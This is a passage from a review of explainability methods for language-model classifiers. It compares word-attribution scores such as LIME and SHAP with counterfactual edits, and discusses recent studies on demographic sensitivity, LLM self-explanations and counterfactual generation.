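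Their figures only partly support this. In the nurse interviews, GPT-4o reacted to race more strongly than any other model (0.72, compared with 0.35 for DeBERTa). Llama reacted weakly to all seven attributes in those interviews, including seniority and department, with sums between 0.21 and 0.23. Unlike the other three models, GPT-4o and Llama were not trained on LIBERTy's data, in which the equations make demographic attributes matter. This could explain a weaker reaction without any deliberate effort by their developers.

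### Word scores and counterfactual edits

Neither benchmark has tested gradients, LIME or SHAP on words. Recent comparisons between word scores and edited texts mostly use a different kind of counterfactual, the smallest edit that changes the predicted label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures the faithfulness of such edits by how often they flip the label. This is a weak test of whether an edit identifies the reason for a prediction. For example, if a classifier lowers its rating by one star for the word "but" and gives no weight to words about the waiter, replacing "but rude" with "and friendly" changes the rating only because it removes "but".

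*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) directly compares feature scores with counterfactuals. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as one product in two shops. The researchers had language models explain their own decisions in both ways, then measured how far the highest-scored features overlapped with the ones edited in the counterfactual. Agreement was low for ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 and higher for Claude-4.6. Low agreement doesn't show which explanation is wrong, and both could be right, since removing a feature and replacing it can have different effects. The models also reported the scores themselves, so the result is little evidence about gradients or SHAP.

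Other researchers use word scores to help write the edits. *FitCF* (2025) takes the highest-scored words from methods such as LIME and integrated gradients, lists them in a prompt and asks a language model to edit the text as little as possible to change the label. *iFlip* (2026) feeds back word scores, the classifier's confidence and written comments, and repeats the edit until the label flips. This is safer than treating the scores as the explanation, because running the classifier on the edited text shows whether a suggestion worked.

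In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) evaluate attribution methods on next-token prediction models using generated counterfactuals instead of deletions. This keeps the texts fluent, which removes the main objection to erasure tests, but it makes the results depend on the generator.
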